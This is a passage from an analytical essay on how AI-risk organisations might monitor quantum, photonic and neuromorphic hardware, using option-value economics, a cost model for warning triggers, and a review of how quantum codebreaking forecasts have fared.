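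A footnote in the same study describes quantum computing as probably distant and poorly suited to training AI, and optical computing as mostly speculative. Neuromorphic chips are mainly useful for running existing models, and in the short term they probably still need the silicon supply chain. An annual review would let regulators revise these judgements, but the study does not specify which hardware developments should lead to which actions.

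The results of some of this scanning are already available for free. GESDA's *Unconventional Computing*, a public survey by a Geneva foundation, covers optical and neuromorphic machines and computing with living cells and lab-grown brain tissue. It finds the clearest road maps in optical and neuromorphic computing, and forecasts transformative breakthroughs in both within five to seven years. An organisation could start from surveys like this and spend its own time on what the hardware would mean for AI risk.

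The argument for waiting must come from economics, which has a well-developed theory of option value, the value of keeping a choice open until we know more.

### What waiting is worth

The idea goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974). *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out its simplest form. An owner can preserve or develop a piece of land in each of two periods, and development is permanent. Nobody yet knows what either choice will be worth in the second period, but the owner will find out before that period starts.

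Let θ stand for the unknown facts, B₂(1, θ) for the second-period benefit of developed land and B₂(0, θ) for that of preserved land. An owner who has preserved the land can learn θ and then take the better choice. An owner who plans everything today can only take the choice with the better average. Option value is the difference between the two, where E means the expected value:

E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

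For example, suppose the land is worth 60 as woodland, while development will be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal odds. Development is worth 50 on average, so an owner who must decide now does better to keep the woodland. An owner who waits to see what development is worth gets 100 half the time and 60 the other half, for an average of 80, so the option to wait is worth 20. The value of this option can never be negative, and it does not depend on the owner disliking risk.

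Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* applies similar reasoning to companies, which usually can't recover the money they put into a factory. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck 1990) gives a worked example. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today, but next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal odds. At an interest rate of 10%, building now brings in an expected $1,100 in today's money, for a profit of $300. The standard rule is to build whenever the expected profit is positive. But a firm that waits a year and builds only if the price rises can expect a profit of $386 in today's money, so the freedom to wait is worth $86.

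Fisher argued that the two theories measure the same thing. A reply, *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, disagrees, and splits the investor's option value into the value of new information and the value of postponement itself. In Pindyck's factory example, waiting is worthwhile only because the firm learns the price. A firm that waited a year and then built whatever the price would expect about $273, which is $27 less than if it had built at once. Learning the price before deciding adds about $114, so the net gain from waiting is the $86, after rounding.

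Waiting therefore has no value if it brings no new information, as Fisher points out. The OECD likewise says that option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to gather new information. Information also has no value if it could not change the decision. An organisation that would never work on photonic chips has no reason to follow the news about them.

The losses from delay can also exceed the value of the information gained. In Pindyck's example, a firm should build immediately if the factory costs less than $642, because the revenue lost by waiting then outweighs the risk of a fall in price. Sometimes the choice is now or never, for instance when a patent is about to expire or a rival is about to enter a market with room for only one firm. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an EA Forum post, makes a similar point about missed opportunities.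 It adds that delay is better only for someone who expects to be better informed later, or expects the action to do more good later, as it might if AI makes research cheaper.

Waiting has little value in the case of quantum codebreaking. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), reports a clear consensus against waiting for a definitive "quantum computer moment" before replacing vulnerable encryption. Switching encryption is slow, and people already know what to install. More information about when that moment will come would change the schedule but not the decision to switch.

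For other hardware, both preparing and waiting can have irreversible effects. A researcher-year spent on preparation can't be recovered, and Pindyck counts hiring as partly irreversible because it costs money to recruit, train and dismiss people. That favours waiting. But the harm from being unprepared may also be permanent, which favours acting early. Choosing between waiting and acting early requires some numbers.

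### A cost model for the three positions

Let *p* be the chance that a new kind of hardware turns out to matter, *L* the loss if it matters and the organisation is unprepared, and *C* the cost of preparing. Let *m* be the cost of monitoring. If the hardware is going to matter, the watch gives a timely warning with probability *q*. If it isn't, the watch gives a false alarm with probability *f*. The expected costs are:

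- Ignoring the hardware: *pL*
- Preparing now: *C*
- Monitoring: *m* + *pqC* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fC*

An organisation that monitors always pays for the monitoring. It also pays to prepare after every warning, true or false, and suffers the full loss if a needed warning doesn't come. Weather forecasters use the same calculation, without the separate monitoring cost, to judge storm warnings, as Stephenson (2025) explains in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*.

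This example uses *L* = 100, *C* = 8, *m* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.1. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any real hardware. With *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.7, monitoring costs 4.78 in total, made up of 0.5 for the watch, 0.56 for preparation after true warnings, 3 for missed warnings and 0.72 for false alarms. The table compares this with two other cases.

| Chance the hardware matters (*p*) | Chance of a timely warning (*q*) | Ignore | Prepare now | Monitor | Cheapest |
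|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 10 | 8 | 4.78 | Monitoring |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 10 | 8 | 8.46 | Preparing now |
| 0.01 | 0.7 | 1 | 8 | 1.65 | Ignoring |

If the hardware has a 10% chance of mattering, monitoring is the cheapest option as long as the chance of a timely warning is above 35%. If the chance of a timely warning is 70%, monitoring is cheapest when the chance that the hardware matters is between about 2% and 19%. These ranges are fairly wide, so an organisation can often choose correctly without precise estimates. It mainly needs to know whether the chance that the hardware matters is closer to 10% or 1%, and whether a warning is likely to come in time.

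In the 1% case, false alarms add 0.79 to the expected loss, more than the watch itself does. Doing nothing would be better even if the watch were free. By Stephenson's formula, with these values of *p*, *C* and *L*, a warning has to be at least 8.6 times as likely when the hardware will matter as when it won't, and here it is only seven times as likely. Stephenson finds that as events become rarer, expected losses depend more on the false-alarm rate and less on how many real events the system catches. An organisation that watches many unlikely technologies should therefore use strict triggers.

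Monitoring time and the chance of a false alarm are easy to underestimate because both grow over the years. If 8 units represent one researcher-year, Moreno's upper figure of 36 hours a year would use up the monitoring budget of 0.5 units in about three years. Ten years would take 1.6 units, raising the total in the first case to 5.88. False alarms are a bigger problem. The model's 10% is the chance of a false alarm over the whole watch. A 10% chance every year would mean a 65% chance of at least one over ten years, and the total for monitoring would then be 8.75 units, more than for preparing at once.

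Another assumption in the model is that preparation prevents the whole loss. If it prevented only half, preparing now would cost 13 in the first case, more than ignoring the hardware. Monitoring would still be the best option, at 8.28, but by a much smaller margin. This matters for photonic and analogue chips because there is no agreement on what a defence against cheaper AI computation would look like.

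Finally, the model weights losses in proportion to their size, while many safety organisations care most about avoiding the very worst outcomes. Stephenson gives an example of a rare weather hazard and a precaution that costs a tenth of the possible loss. The best false-alarm rate was 8% for minimising the average loss and 23% for limiting unusually large losses. An organisation focused on catastrophe should therefore accept more false alarms than one minimising its average loss, which counts against the advice to keep triggers strict for unlikely technologies.

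### Where the three positions disagree

Sevilla and Moreno's argument to alignment researchers is mostly about *p* and *L*. Moreno is 95% confident that advanced AI would not use quantum computing, which puts *p* at about 0.05. *L* is also small if researchers can treat a quantum computer as a fast black box, because they would then lose little by being unprepared. With *p* = 0.05 and *L* = 20, the expected loss is 1 from ignoring quantum computers and 1.84 from monitoring them.

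Schiffer's concern is about *L*. If the loss is 1,000 instead of 100, with the other figures as in the first case, the expected loss is 8 from preparing now and nearly 32 from monitoring, because a missed warning does so much more damage. If 8 units represent a researcher-year, then 100 units are only 12.5 researcher-years, a plausible loss for an organisation whose research becomes obsolete but far too small for a global catastrophe. However, a high enough *L* can justify preparing for almost anything. A very large loss also makes it less believable that one researcher-year of preparation would prevent all of it.

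The lead-time argument is mainly about *q*, because its supporters expect warnings to come too late. If photonic designs scale up differently from today's leading machines, as Huber says they might, *q* would also be lower, at least for people who watch only those machines.

People who disagree about these positions can therefore argue about specific quantities. Past forecasts of quantum computing are evidence about *q*, and the long effort to replace vulnerable encryption is evidence about *C*. Organisations will also reach different answers. An alignment team and a government archive can agree on when a quantum computer will arrive and still choose differently, because the archive has far more to lose.

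### Good and poor triggers

A better trigger raises *q* without raising *f* by much. The largest number that a quantum computer has factored is a poor trigger for now. In a Hacker News discussion of a post by Aaronson, the user Strilanc wrote that factoring will become a reasonable measure later but currently gives little sign of progress in fault tolerance, the ability to compute correctly despite hardware errors. A trigger set at factoring a 100-digit number would almost never cause a false alarm, but it would probably go off too late to be useful.

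A better trigger would be two independent groups performing operations on at least ten logical qubits with fewer than one error per million operations. Quantinuum's experiment came within about a factor of five of that rate, but only while storing a logical qubit, which is easier than operating on one. Google's error rate was more than a thousand times too high. Codebreaking needs error rates about a billion times lower than the trigger does, so the trigger should leave some time to prepare. It would miss improvements in algorithms, so it needs a second trigger alongside it, such as a published estimate that an attack needs at most ten times as many physical qubits as the largest existing machine has. The April 2026 estimate of 25,000 qubits for elliptic-curve encryption would probably have met that condition. Neither trigger would detect results that researchers keep secret, so the organisation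 should lower its estimate of *q* if researchers start publishing much less.

Many AI rules use thresholds based on floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computation. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (2026) argues that such thresholds miss the gains from neuromorphic chips, which compute only when a relevant signal arrives. It points to IBM's brain-inspired NorthPole chip and recommends instead measuring energy and delay per token (a short piece of text that a language model processes).

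A good trigger for AI hardware would therefore be an independent laboratory measuring a tenfold fall in energy per token on a current language model, together with a manufacturer taking orders for thousands of units. The measurement should cover the whole machine, including any conversion between light and electronic signals. A company announcing a chip with ten times as many operations per second would be a poor trigger. Requiring orders would exclude laboratory demonstrations that never reach the market, but it would also delay the warning, which is acceptable if the response takes months but not if it takes a decade.

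An organisation that works on compute governance should watch for changes to the conditions that make oversight through chips effective. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* explains that this oversight works best when advanced AI needs a lot of computation, computation is expensive, and large training runs need large data centres. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) rely on similar conditions in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring monitoring of runs above 10²² FLOP. They think verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised and frontier developers need thousands of them, but they acknowledge that new development methods could make the agreement less effective.

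A suitable trigger would be someone training a model on hardware from outside the supply chain that authorities track, if that model would normally take 10²² FLOP to train. This amount is a hundredth of the scale the agreement would ban, so regulators would have some time to respond. A faster chip from an existing manufacturer would not be a trigger, because regulators could add it to their lists.

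Any numerical trigger will go out of date. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes several ways developers can get more capability without crossing a threshold for training computation. They can use more computation when a model answers, train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, or fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the original computation. An organisation should set a review date for each trigger, and a yearly review would be enough for most hardware.

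### Will anyone act on the warning?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still expect monitoring to fail in practice. People who watch for a distant danger get used to waiting, and they may find reasons to wait longer when the trigger fires. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, accounted for this problem in the weather model by adding a compliance rate, the chance that people act on a warning.

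If *a* is that chance, the monitoring formula needs *aq* in place of *q* and *af* in place of *f*, because acting on fewer warnings reduces both the benefit of true ones and the cost of false ones. If the organisation acts on only half its warnings, monitoring in the first case costs 7.64, barely less than preparing now. If it acts on fewer than about 44%, preparing now costs less. The objection is therefore serious, but it doesn't show that monitoring always fails.

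Roulston and Smith illustrate the problem with Aesop's fable. In their version, running to help costs $60 and the sheep at risk are worth $600, so the villagers should respond whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%. That policy could mean up to nine false alarms for every real wolf, but the villagers gave up after two or three. If people's willingness to act rises in proportion to the certainty required for a warning, and the precaution is cheap, the best policy is to warn only when the probability reaches about 58%. The UK Met Office used a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather.

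Using that threshold for hardware would be risky, because by the time an organisation is 58% sure, it may be too late to prepare. The benefit might also be small. Roulston and Smith find that choosing the best threshold reduces costs by less than 5% when confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms. They also describe the relationship between false alarms and action as poorly understood, so there is no measured rate to compare with the 44% that monitoring needs.

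One advantage a safety organisation has over a weather service is that it can commit itself in advance. It can write down who will respond to each trigger, set aside the money, and require a written reason from anyone who wants to do nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI both planned to migrate their own systems earlier because of the weaknesses they disclosed in December 2026. That is encouraging, but it is an easy test, because both companies use the affected encryption and the replacement standards already existed.

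A smaller first response would also help. When a trigger fires, the organisation could commission a 100-hour study, the size of project that Sevilla recommended for quantum timelines and regulation, instead of committing a researcher-year. A false alarm would then cost about 0.4 instead of 8, provided the study recognised it as false. Managers can also spare two and a half weeks much more easily than a year. In the case with a 1% chance that the hardware matters, the smaller response cuts the cost of monitoring from 1.65 to 0.90, slightly less than the cost of ignoring the hardware. But if the study wrongly dismissed one real warning in five, monitoring would cost 1.03, again more than ignoring the hardware.

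## How accurate forecasts of quantum computing have been

Cheap monitoring works only if a warning comes early enough to act on. Forecasts of quantum computing offer a test of whether warnings come that early, because some of the predicted dates have passed. These forecasts come from expert surveys, extrapolated hardware trends, and calculations of how large a machine a cryptographic attack would need.

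### Expert surveys

The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian body that serves the financial industry, has published a survey of quantum computing experts every year since 2019. Michele Mosca and Marco Piani, who write the survey, work at evolutionQ, a company that sells quantum-safe security products. The experts estimate how likely it is that, within the next 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years, somebody will build a quantum computer that can factor a 2048-bit number, the size used in RSA-2048 keys, in less than 24 hours.

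In *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, Mosca and Piani (2024) ask each expert to pick one of seven ranges, from below 1% to above 99%, with the middle one covering 30% to 70%. They then calculate two averages, a high one from the top of each range and a low one from the bottom.

The table starts in 2022, and its earlier figures come from *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023* (Mosca and Piani, 2024). The newest edition, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, came out in March 2026. Entries marked "up to" give only the high reading.

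| Survey | Experts | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 40 | up to 6% | up to 27% |
| 2023 | 37 | up to 11% | up to 31% |
| 2024 | 32 | 5–14% | 19–34% |
| 2025 | 26 | – | 28–49% |

The five-year periods covered by the 2019, 2020 and 2021 forecasts have ended. Nobody is known to have built such a machine, so the outcome was no each time. The forecasts were all below 14%, the 2024 figure, which Mosca and Piani described as the highest five-year average in the series so far. The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. A forecast of 14% followed by a no scores about 0.02.

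That record is weak evidence of accuracy, although it looks excellent. Someone who knew no physics and always answered 0% would have a perfect score. Suppose one expert gives a 14% chance that such a machine will be built within five years, and another gives 1%. If none is built, the result favours the second expert by a factor of only 1.15 (99% divided by 86%). It would take 17 separate five-year periods, or 85 years, without such a machine to favour the second expert by a factor of ten. The three forecast periods also overlap, so a machine built in 2023 would have counted against all three forecasts.

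The average also depends on very few people. In 2024, 18 of the 32 experts put the five-year chance below 1%, while three put it at about 50% or higher. Those three account for half of the 14% average.

A more informative check is whether the expected date keeps moving later. In the 2024 edition, Mosca and Piani found that the forecasts for any given year stayed roughly the same from survey to survey, especially among the 14 experts who had answered every time, which counts in the experts' favour. However, Marin Ivezic (2026), in a review also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, reports that the 2019 to 2021 surveys gave higher probabilities for the mid-2030s than the newest one does. Mosca and Piani attribute the dip in 2022 and 2023 to tighter venture capital and paused research after the pandemic. The ten-year figure is therefore at a record partly because forecasts have recovered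 from that dip, and partly because the survey now asks about a later year.

Ivezic, who runs a quantum security consultancy, also thinks the sample is too small. It fell from nearly 50 experts in 2021, according to Inside Quantum Technology, to 26. He argues that two or three people changing their answers could produce a headline. That is a little unfair, because one expert moving from "below 30%" to "about 50%" raises the high average by 1.5 points, so it would take about ten such moves to explain the latest 15-point rise. A change in who answers is a bigger problem. If the six most sceptical experts of 2024 had dropped out and nobody else had changed their mind, the high average would have risen from 34% to 42%, about half of the increase.

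His best criticism is that the survey's answers were out of date when readers saw them, because several of the largest recent reductions in the computing resources needed for an attack appeared in the weeks after the survey closed.

### Extrapolating the hardware trend

Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, tried to rely on data instead of opinion. They collected published figures for 52 machines from 2003 to early 2020 and tracked the number of physical qubits and the error rate of operations on two qubits. They combined these into an index, the generalised logical qubit, which estimates how many reliable qubits a machine could support:

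*N* × [4 log(√10 *p* / 10⁻¹⁸) / log(0.01 / *p*) + 1]⁻²

Here *N* is the number of physical qubits, *p* is the error rate, 10⁻¹⁸ is the error rate they set for a logical qubit, and 0.01 is the approximate error-correction threshold. If *p* is 0.1%, the bracketed term is 63, so each generalised logical qubit requires 63², or about 4,000, physical qubits. The index can be less than one, so it can track machines too small to hold one such qubit.

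For superconducting machines, the leading type, Sevilla and Riedel picked out each new record for qubit count and for error rate since 2007. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each series, which assumes steady exponential progress, and extended both lines into the future. They then repeated this on 1,000 random resamplings of the data to see how much the answer varied. The model gave these dates:

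- One generalised logical qubit, their milestone for early fault tolerance, would arrive between early 2026 and early 2033 with 90% confidence. The median was early 2030.
- A total of 4,100, enough to break RSA-2048, would arrive between mid-2039 and mid-2058 with 90% confidence. The median was early 2050.

Sevilla and Riedel thought these dates were, if anything, too early. They had used only the best reported results and doubted that error rates would keep falling exponentially. Experts were much more optimistic. Half of those in the 2019 survey thought a machine that could break RSA-2048 was likely by 2035, whereas the model's probability of one by then was less than 5%.

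Whether the first forecast was right depends on how the milestone is defined. *Quantum Horizon* (Gershteyn and Alber, 2026) estimates that the largest machines in June 2026 had about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits. Even with an error rate of 0.1%, such a machine would score only 0.3 on the index. So by the formula, nobody reached the milestone before 2026, as the model had predicted with 95% confidence.

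But Sevilla and Riedel also described the milestone in words, as "proof-of-concept fault-tolerant computation", and by that standard the forecast looks too slow. In August 2024, Google reported a logical qubit whose error rate more than halved with each step up in code distance. In *And yet quantum computing continues to progress*, Aaronson reported that Microsoft and Quantinuum may have been the first to perform error-corrected operations on two qubits with substantially fewer errors than uncorrected ones. Many people would call these results a proof of concept. They don't count under the index because it requires an error rate of 10⁻¹⁸, a thousand times lower than the rate Troyer and colleagues think codebreaking needs. Anyone who sets a trigger faces the same problem, because a milestone's description in words and its numerical definition can be met years apart.

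The earliest date in the RSA-2048 forecast is still 13 years away, but its estimate of how many qubits the attack needs is already obsolete. The forecast used 4,100 generalised logical qubits, which correspond to about 16 million physical qubits at an error rate of 0.1%. By 2025 the best estimate for the same attack was about 900,000 physical qubits, or 18 times fewer. In the model's median case, the index doubles about every 20 months, so an 18-fold saving would bring the median forward by about seven years, from 2050 to about 2043. A similar adjustment moves the date with a 5% chance from 2039 to about 2035. These corrections are rough, but they show that the extrapolation, though described as optimistic, was too cautious about the qubit requirement, the one thing it held fixed.

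Some people expected algorithms to improve. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2026) notes that his slides for a 2023 talk listed ignoring advances in algorithms as a common mistake. Sevilla and Riedel had allowed for faster hardware, but not for better algorithms making the target easier to reach.

### The shrinking machine

A resource estimate is a calculation of how many qubits and how much time an attack would need. People can compare it with existing machines, but it doesn't predict when the attack will be possible. Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå published the standard estimate for RSA-2048 in 2019, and Gidney, who works at Google, replaced it in 2025. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, March 2026) estimates the resources needed to break the 256-bit elliptic curve that protects Bitcoin.

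All three calculations assume an error rate of 0.1%, a microsecond per round of error correction, and a flat chip on which each qubit interacts only with its neighbours. Żarski and colleagues collected the figures.

| Estimate | Target | Logical qubits | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå (2019) | RSA-2048 | about 6,190 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney (2025) | RSA-2048 | 1,399 | 897,864 | under a week |
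| Babbush and colleagues (2026) | 256-bit elliptic curve | 1,200 to 1,450 | under 500,000 | minutes |

Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* describes the 2025 result as a 20-fold decrease in qubits. Part of that decrease came from running for longer. Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher had found a way to factor a number with far fewer logical qubits but many more operations, and Gidney made the method practical. The 2019 design uses 160 million qubit-hours (20 million qubits for eight hours). The 2025 design would use nearly as many, about 150 million, if it ran for the full week.

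The smaller machine is still a large gain for a codebreaker, because building the qubits is much harder than waiting a few days. The Global Risk Institute's survey question, however, is about a machine that finishes within 24 hours. If somebody built Gidney's million-qubit computer and broke RSA-2048 in five days, the correct answer to that question would still be no.

The elliptic-curve estimate fell without this trade-off. Gershteyn and Alber cite a 2017 calculation that needed 2,330 logical qubits and 230 billion Toffoli gates, the operations that use most of the resources in these attacks. Babbush and colleagues' version needs at most 90 million Toffoli gates, about 2,500 times fewer, and they estimate that it needs nearly 20 times fewer physical qubits than earlier work did.

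The design itself was withheld, but according to Żarski and colleagues, in June 2026 an independent team openly published a method for the main subroutine that needs similar resources. A public contest to improve the same subroutine followed. By late July, the best entry's qubit count multiplied by its gate count was more than 50% below the reference design's, although resources are counted differently for the two. Żarski and colleagues describe this progress as partly AI-assisted, so future estimates could fall faster than past ones did.

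David Shaw concludes in *Q-Day accelerated timeline across wider attack surface* that RSA-2048 is now the wrong benchmark, because elliptic-curve cryptography is likely to be broken first. The institute still asks about RSA-2048 so that its surveys remain comparable. That is a good reason, but it means the best-known forecast is about the harder target.

Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* describes much lower estimates, with the number of qubits needed falling from tens of millions to a million, then to 100,000 in February 2026, and then to 10,000. *4,099 Qubits* points out that only the first drop, from 2019 to 2025, compares like with like. The last two figures are for machines that nobody has built. The 100,000-qubit machine replaces the surface code with a more compact error-correcting code that needs different connections between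 qubits. The 10,000-qubit machine uses neutral atoms, which Babbush and colleagues class as "slow-clock" hardware because each operation takes much longer.

### Theory against hardware

In 2019, Google's leading chip had 53 working qubits, and the estimated 20 million needed to break RSA-2048 was about 380,000 times as many. The 2025 estimate is about 8,600 times the 105 qubits on Willow, the chip behind Google's August 2024 results. This ratio has therefore shrunk 44-fold, with better theory contributing a factor of 22 and the larger chip a factor of two.

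If one counts every qubit regardless of quality, hardware progress almost matches that of the theorists. IBM went from 53 qubits in 2019 to 1,121 on its Condor chip in 2023, a 21-fold increase. The other large machine on Gershteyn and Alber's list, Atom Computing's array of 1,180 atoms, also dates from 2023. The record for qubit count has barely moved since then, while the requirement for breaking RSA-2048 has fallen 22-fold. Sevilla and Riedel also found that machines with more qubits tended to have higher error rates, though the pattern was weak among superconducting machines alone. Qubit count is therefore a poor measure of how close a machine is to running Shor's algorithm.

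The most important hardware progress was in error rates, which these ratios don't measure. In December 2025, Aaronson wrote that several types of machine could now perform two-qubit operations with better than 99.9% accuracy, which meets the 0.1% error rate that Gidney and Ekerå assumed in 2019. Without the engineering work that achieved this, the lower qubit counts would mean little.

Even so, advances in theory probably moved the expected date more than advances in hardware did. The estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 halved about every 16 months between 2019 and 2025. Gershteyn and Alber assume that the number of qubits on the best machine doubles every 1.0 to 2.5 years. At those rates, hardware alone would take between 4.5 and 11 years to narrow the gap between available and required qubits as much as theory did in six.

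### Forecasts from 2029 to never

Current forecasts for a codebreaking quantum computer differ by more than 20 years. Some of the earliest dates come from people close to the hardware. In April 2026, Scott Aaronson warned that hardware experts now expect such a machine by around 2029 (Ivezic, 2026, *Aaronson Warns*).

Aaronson had been more cautious a few months earlier. He said he did not know exactly how many years the engineering would take, but that results in 2025 had made him take the road maps of Google, Quantinuum, QuEra and PsiQuantum for 2028 or 2029 more seriously. In *Quantum Investment Bros*, he also called it a "live possibility" that an error-corrected quantum computer would run Shor's algorithm before the next US presidential election, in November 2028, and he would count a machine that only factored 15. This forecast is useful to watch because it has a clear deadline, but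 a machine could meet it and still be very far from breaking RSA-2048.

In his 2023 slides, Bernstein gave even odds that a secret quantum computer would break RSA-2048 by 2029, and the same odds that a public one would do so by 2032. Project Eleven, a company that works on quantum threats to blockchains, uses 2033 as its baseline. The experts in the newest Global Risk Institute survey put the chance at 51–70% within the next 15 years, or by about 2041.

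Gershteyn and Alber, who come from biomedical and AI organisations, combined the surveys with a model of hardware progress. The surveys alone pointed to 2038–2040 and the hardware model alone to about 2052. They weighted the two equally because they had no principled reason to favour either. This gave about a one-in-six chance by 2035, 30% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. The chance by 2035 ranged from 8% to 24% depending on how much weight they gave the surveys.

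The hardware model probably underestimates how quickly the number of qubits needed for an attack will fall. It assumes that this number will halve every 4 to 20 years, but for RSA-2048 it recently halved every 16 months. Theorists can't sustain that pace indefinitely, but even the model's fastest rate is only a third of it.

The disagreement between 2029 and 2052 is largely about which kind of machine will break encryption. Growing from 1,180 qubits to 500,000 by the end of 2029 would mean doubling about every four months, far faster than anyone has managed. Growing to 10,000 would mean doubling about once a year. So 2029 is plausible if the neutral-atom designs work roughly as proposed, or if some company can jump straight to a much larger machine. If codebreaking needs half a million superconducting qubits, doubling once a year would reach that number in about 2035. New experiments can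 settle which kind of machine will work, and anyone tracking the field should follow that question more closely than the average forecast date.

A few sceptics think large-scale quantum computers may never work. The mathematician Gil Kalai has long doubted that they are possible, although Aaronson says that each new experiment makes this view harder for him to take seriously. Four of the 32 experts in the 2024 survey put the chance of breaking RSA-2048 within 30 years below 70%. Another respondent put the chance within ten years at "near-zero" but warned that progress could accelerate very suddenly.

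In a comment under Aaronson's December 2025 post, Gidney gave a good reason not to dismiss the sceptics yet, which is that current error rates could be masking unknown sources of error. In one set of simplified tests, errors stopped falling at about one in a million, which the researchers attributed to high-energy events such as cosmic rays. A redesigned chip lowered that floor to about one in ten billion. The full error-correction experiment in the same paper had an error rate of about one in a thousand, too high to reveal either floor. Gidney said he would consider the argument won at about one error per trillion logical operations, and he gave more than 90% odds that somebody would reach that rate before 2030. Quantinuum's best logical qubit still has about five errors per million rounds, so his forecast requires a more than million-fold improvement in about three years. If each step up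 in code distance continued to cut errors by the factor of 12 that Quantinuum has shown, that would take about six more steps.

### Lessons from other technologies

Sevilla and Riedel drew on two general studies of how technologies develop. Farmer and Lafond (2016) found that the costs of many technologies, including transistors and genome sequencing, changed exponentially, which gives some support for extending a trend line. Katja Grace (2020) looked for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends and found robust ones in 32% of them, or about a 0.1% chance of a jump per trend per year. At that rate, there is only about a 3% chance that a jump will upset a 30-year forecast of any one trend.

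These results make hardware trends look fairly dependable, but they would have been falsely reassuring here, because more efficient attacks reduced how much the hardware must improve to break encryption without changing the trend in qubit counts or error rates. Both studies also measured only trends, so they can't show how often a forecast that names a year, such as "by 2035", comes true.

Sevilla and Riedel tested their method on past data by fitting the model to machines built up to a given year and predicting the records that followed. Nine of ten outcomes fell inside the 90% range, as expected of a well-calibrated model. However, the predictions looked only one to four years ahead, and several covered the same year. The test is good evidence that the method works for short-term forecasts, but it provides almost no evidence about forecasts for 2050.

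Forecasts about institutions may be easier than forecasts about building a quantum computer, which has no public schedule. RAND's *Future Quantum Computers May Pose Threat to Today's Most-Secure Communications* (2020) forecast the first post-quantum standards within five years, and NIST released them a little over four years later. NIST had been running a public competition since 2016, so RAND was predicting the end of a process that anyone could follow.

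### How much warning a watcher would have had

Anyone carefully following both experiments and resource estimates would have noticed at least three clear warning signs by spring 2026. The table shows how much warning each gives if a codebreaking machine arrives at the end of 2029, as the most urgent forecasts suggest, or at the end of 2035.

| Sign | Date | Warning if 2029 | Warning if 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
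| Google more than halves errors with each step up in code distance | August 2024 | about 5 years | about 11 years |
| RSA-2048 estimate falls below a million qubits | May 2025 | about 4½ years | about 10½ years |
| Neutral-atom estimate falls to 10,000 qubits | March 2026 | under 4 years | under 10 years |

These warnings leave enough time for a 100-hour study, a researcher-year of planning, or hiring a specialist. In the main example of the cost model for monitoring, the chance of a timely warning had to exceed 35%, and the quantum record suggests a much higher chance for responses of this size. But NIST estimates that a new algorithm takes 10 to 20 years to spread. Anyone who had waited for the first of these signs before starting to replace vulnerable encryption would finish too late for a machine in 2029, and could easily be too late for one in 2035.

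Secret work by states or companies could shorten the warning. In the newest survey, 22 experts considered how much it might matter. Ivezic reports that most thought it could shift the timeline by two years or more, and about a quarter said more than three. If the first machine is secret and arrives three years before the first public one, a five-year warning is reduced to two years.

A poorly worded trigger could also go off at the wrong time. The trigger suggested earlier was a published estimate within ten times the size of the largest machine. The 10,000-atom design would have set it off in March 2026, because Atom Computing already had 1,180 atoms. But the estimate from Babbush and colleagues, published the same month, was still more than 400 times the size of the largest machine. The trigger should therefore name the type of hardware and the maximum running time, and whoever monitors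 it should check that the estimate and the machine match on both.

There will probably be less warning about other unproven hardware than about quantum computing, because it has no annual expert survey and no theorists who publish estimates of the resources an attack would need. Anyone tracking it would have to decide what to measure before there was any record to follow. Even for quantum computing, the forecasts covered only one way of breaking encryption. They gave no warning of the weaknesses that AI models found in 2026, because nobody had asked the experts about them.

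## How hype distorts what forecasters see

People who follow unproven hardware get most of their information from those who build it, sell it or compete for grants to study it. If these sources exaggerate, the people relying on them get more false alarms. An organisation can tolerate very little hype when it monitors hardware that is unlikely to matter. In the earlier cost model, if the hardware has a 1% chance of mattering, monitoring costs more than doing nothing once the chance of a false alarm passes 2%. If the hardware has a 10% chance, monitoring stays cheaper than preparing at once until the chance of a false alarm reaches about 55%.

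### Why early dates pay

In late 2022, Soto-Sanfiel, Chong and Latorre held focus groups with 24 quantum physicists in the United Arab Emirates for *Hype in Science Communication* (2023). Most participants said that scientists generate hype, and a similar share said the same of large companies. The physicists saw hype as crucial for winning grants, disliked creating it, and blamed the academic system. The sample was small and recruited through the researchers' contacts, so the study shows that scientists have a motive to hype their work, but not how far this shifts any forecast.

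Hype would matter most in company road maps. *Quantum Computing Technology Roadmaps and Capability Assessment for Scientific Computing* (2025) found that vendors' plans run ahead of the US Department of Energy's road map and promise very large machines within ten years. Vendors know things about their machines that a government department doesn't, so the gap alone doesn't prove exaggeration. But companies that publish cautious dates risk losing investors to bolder competitors.

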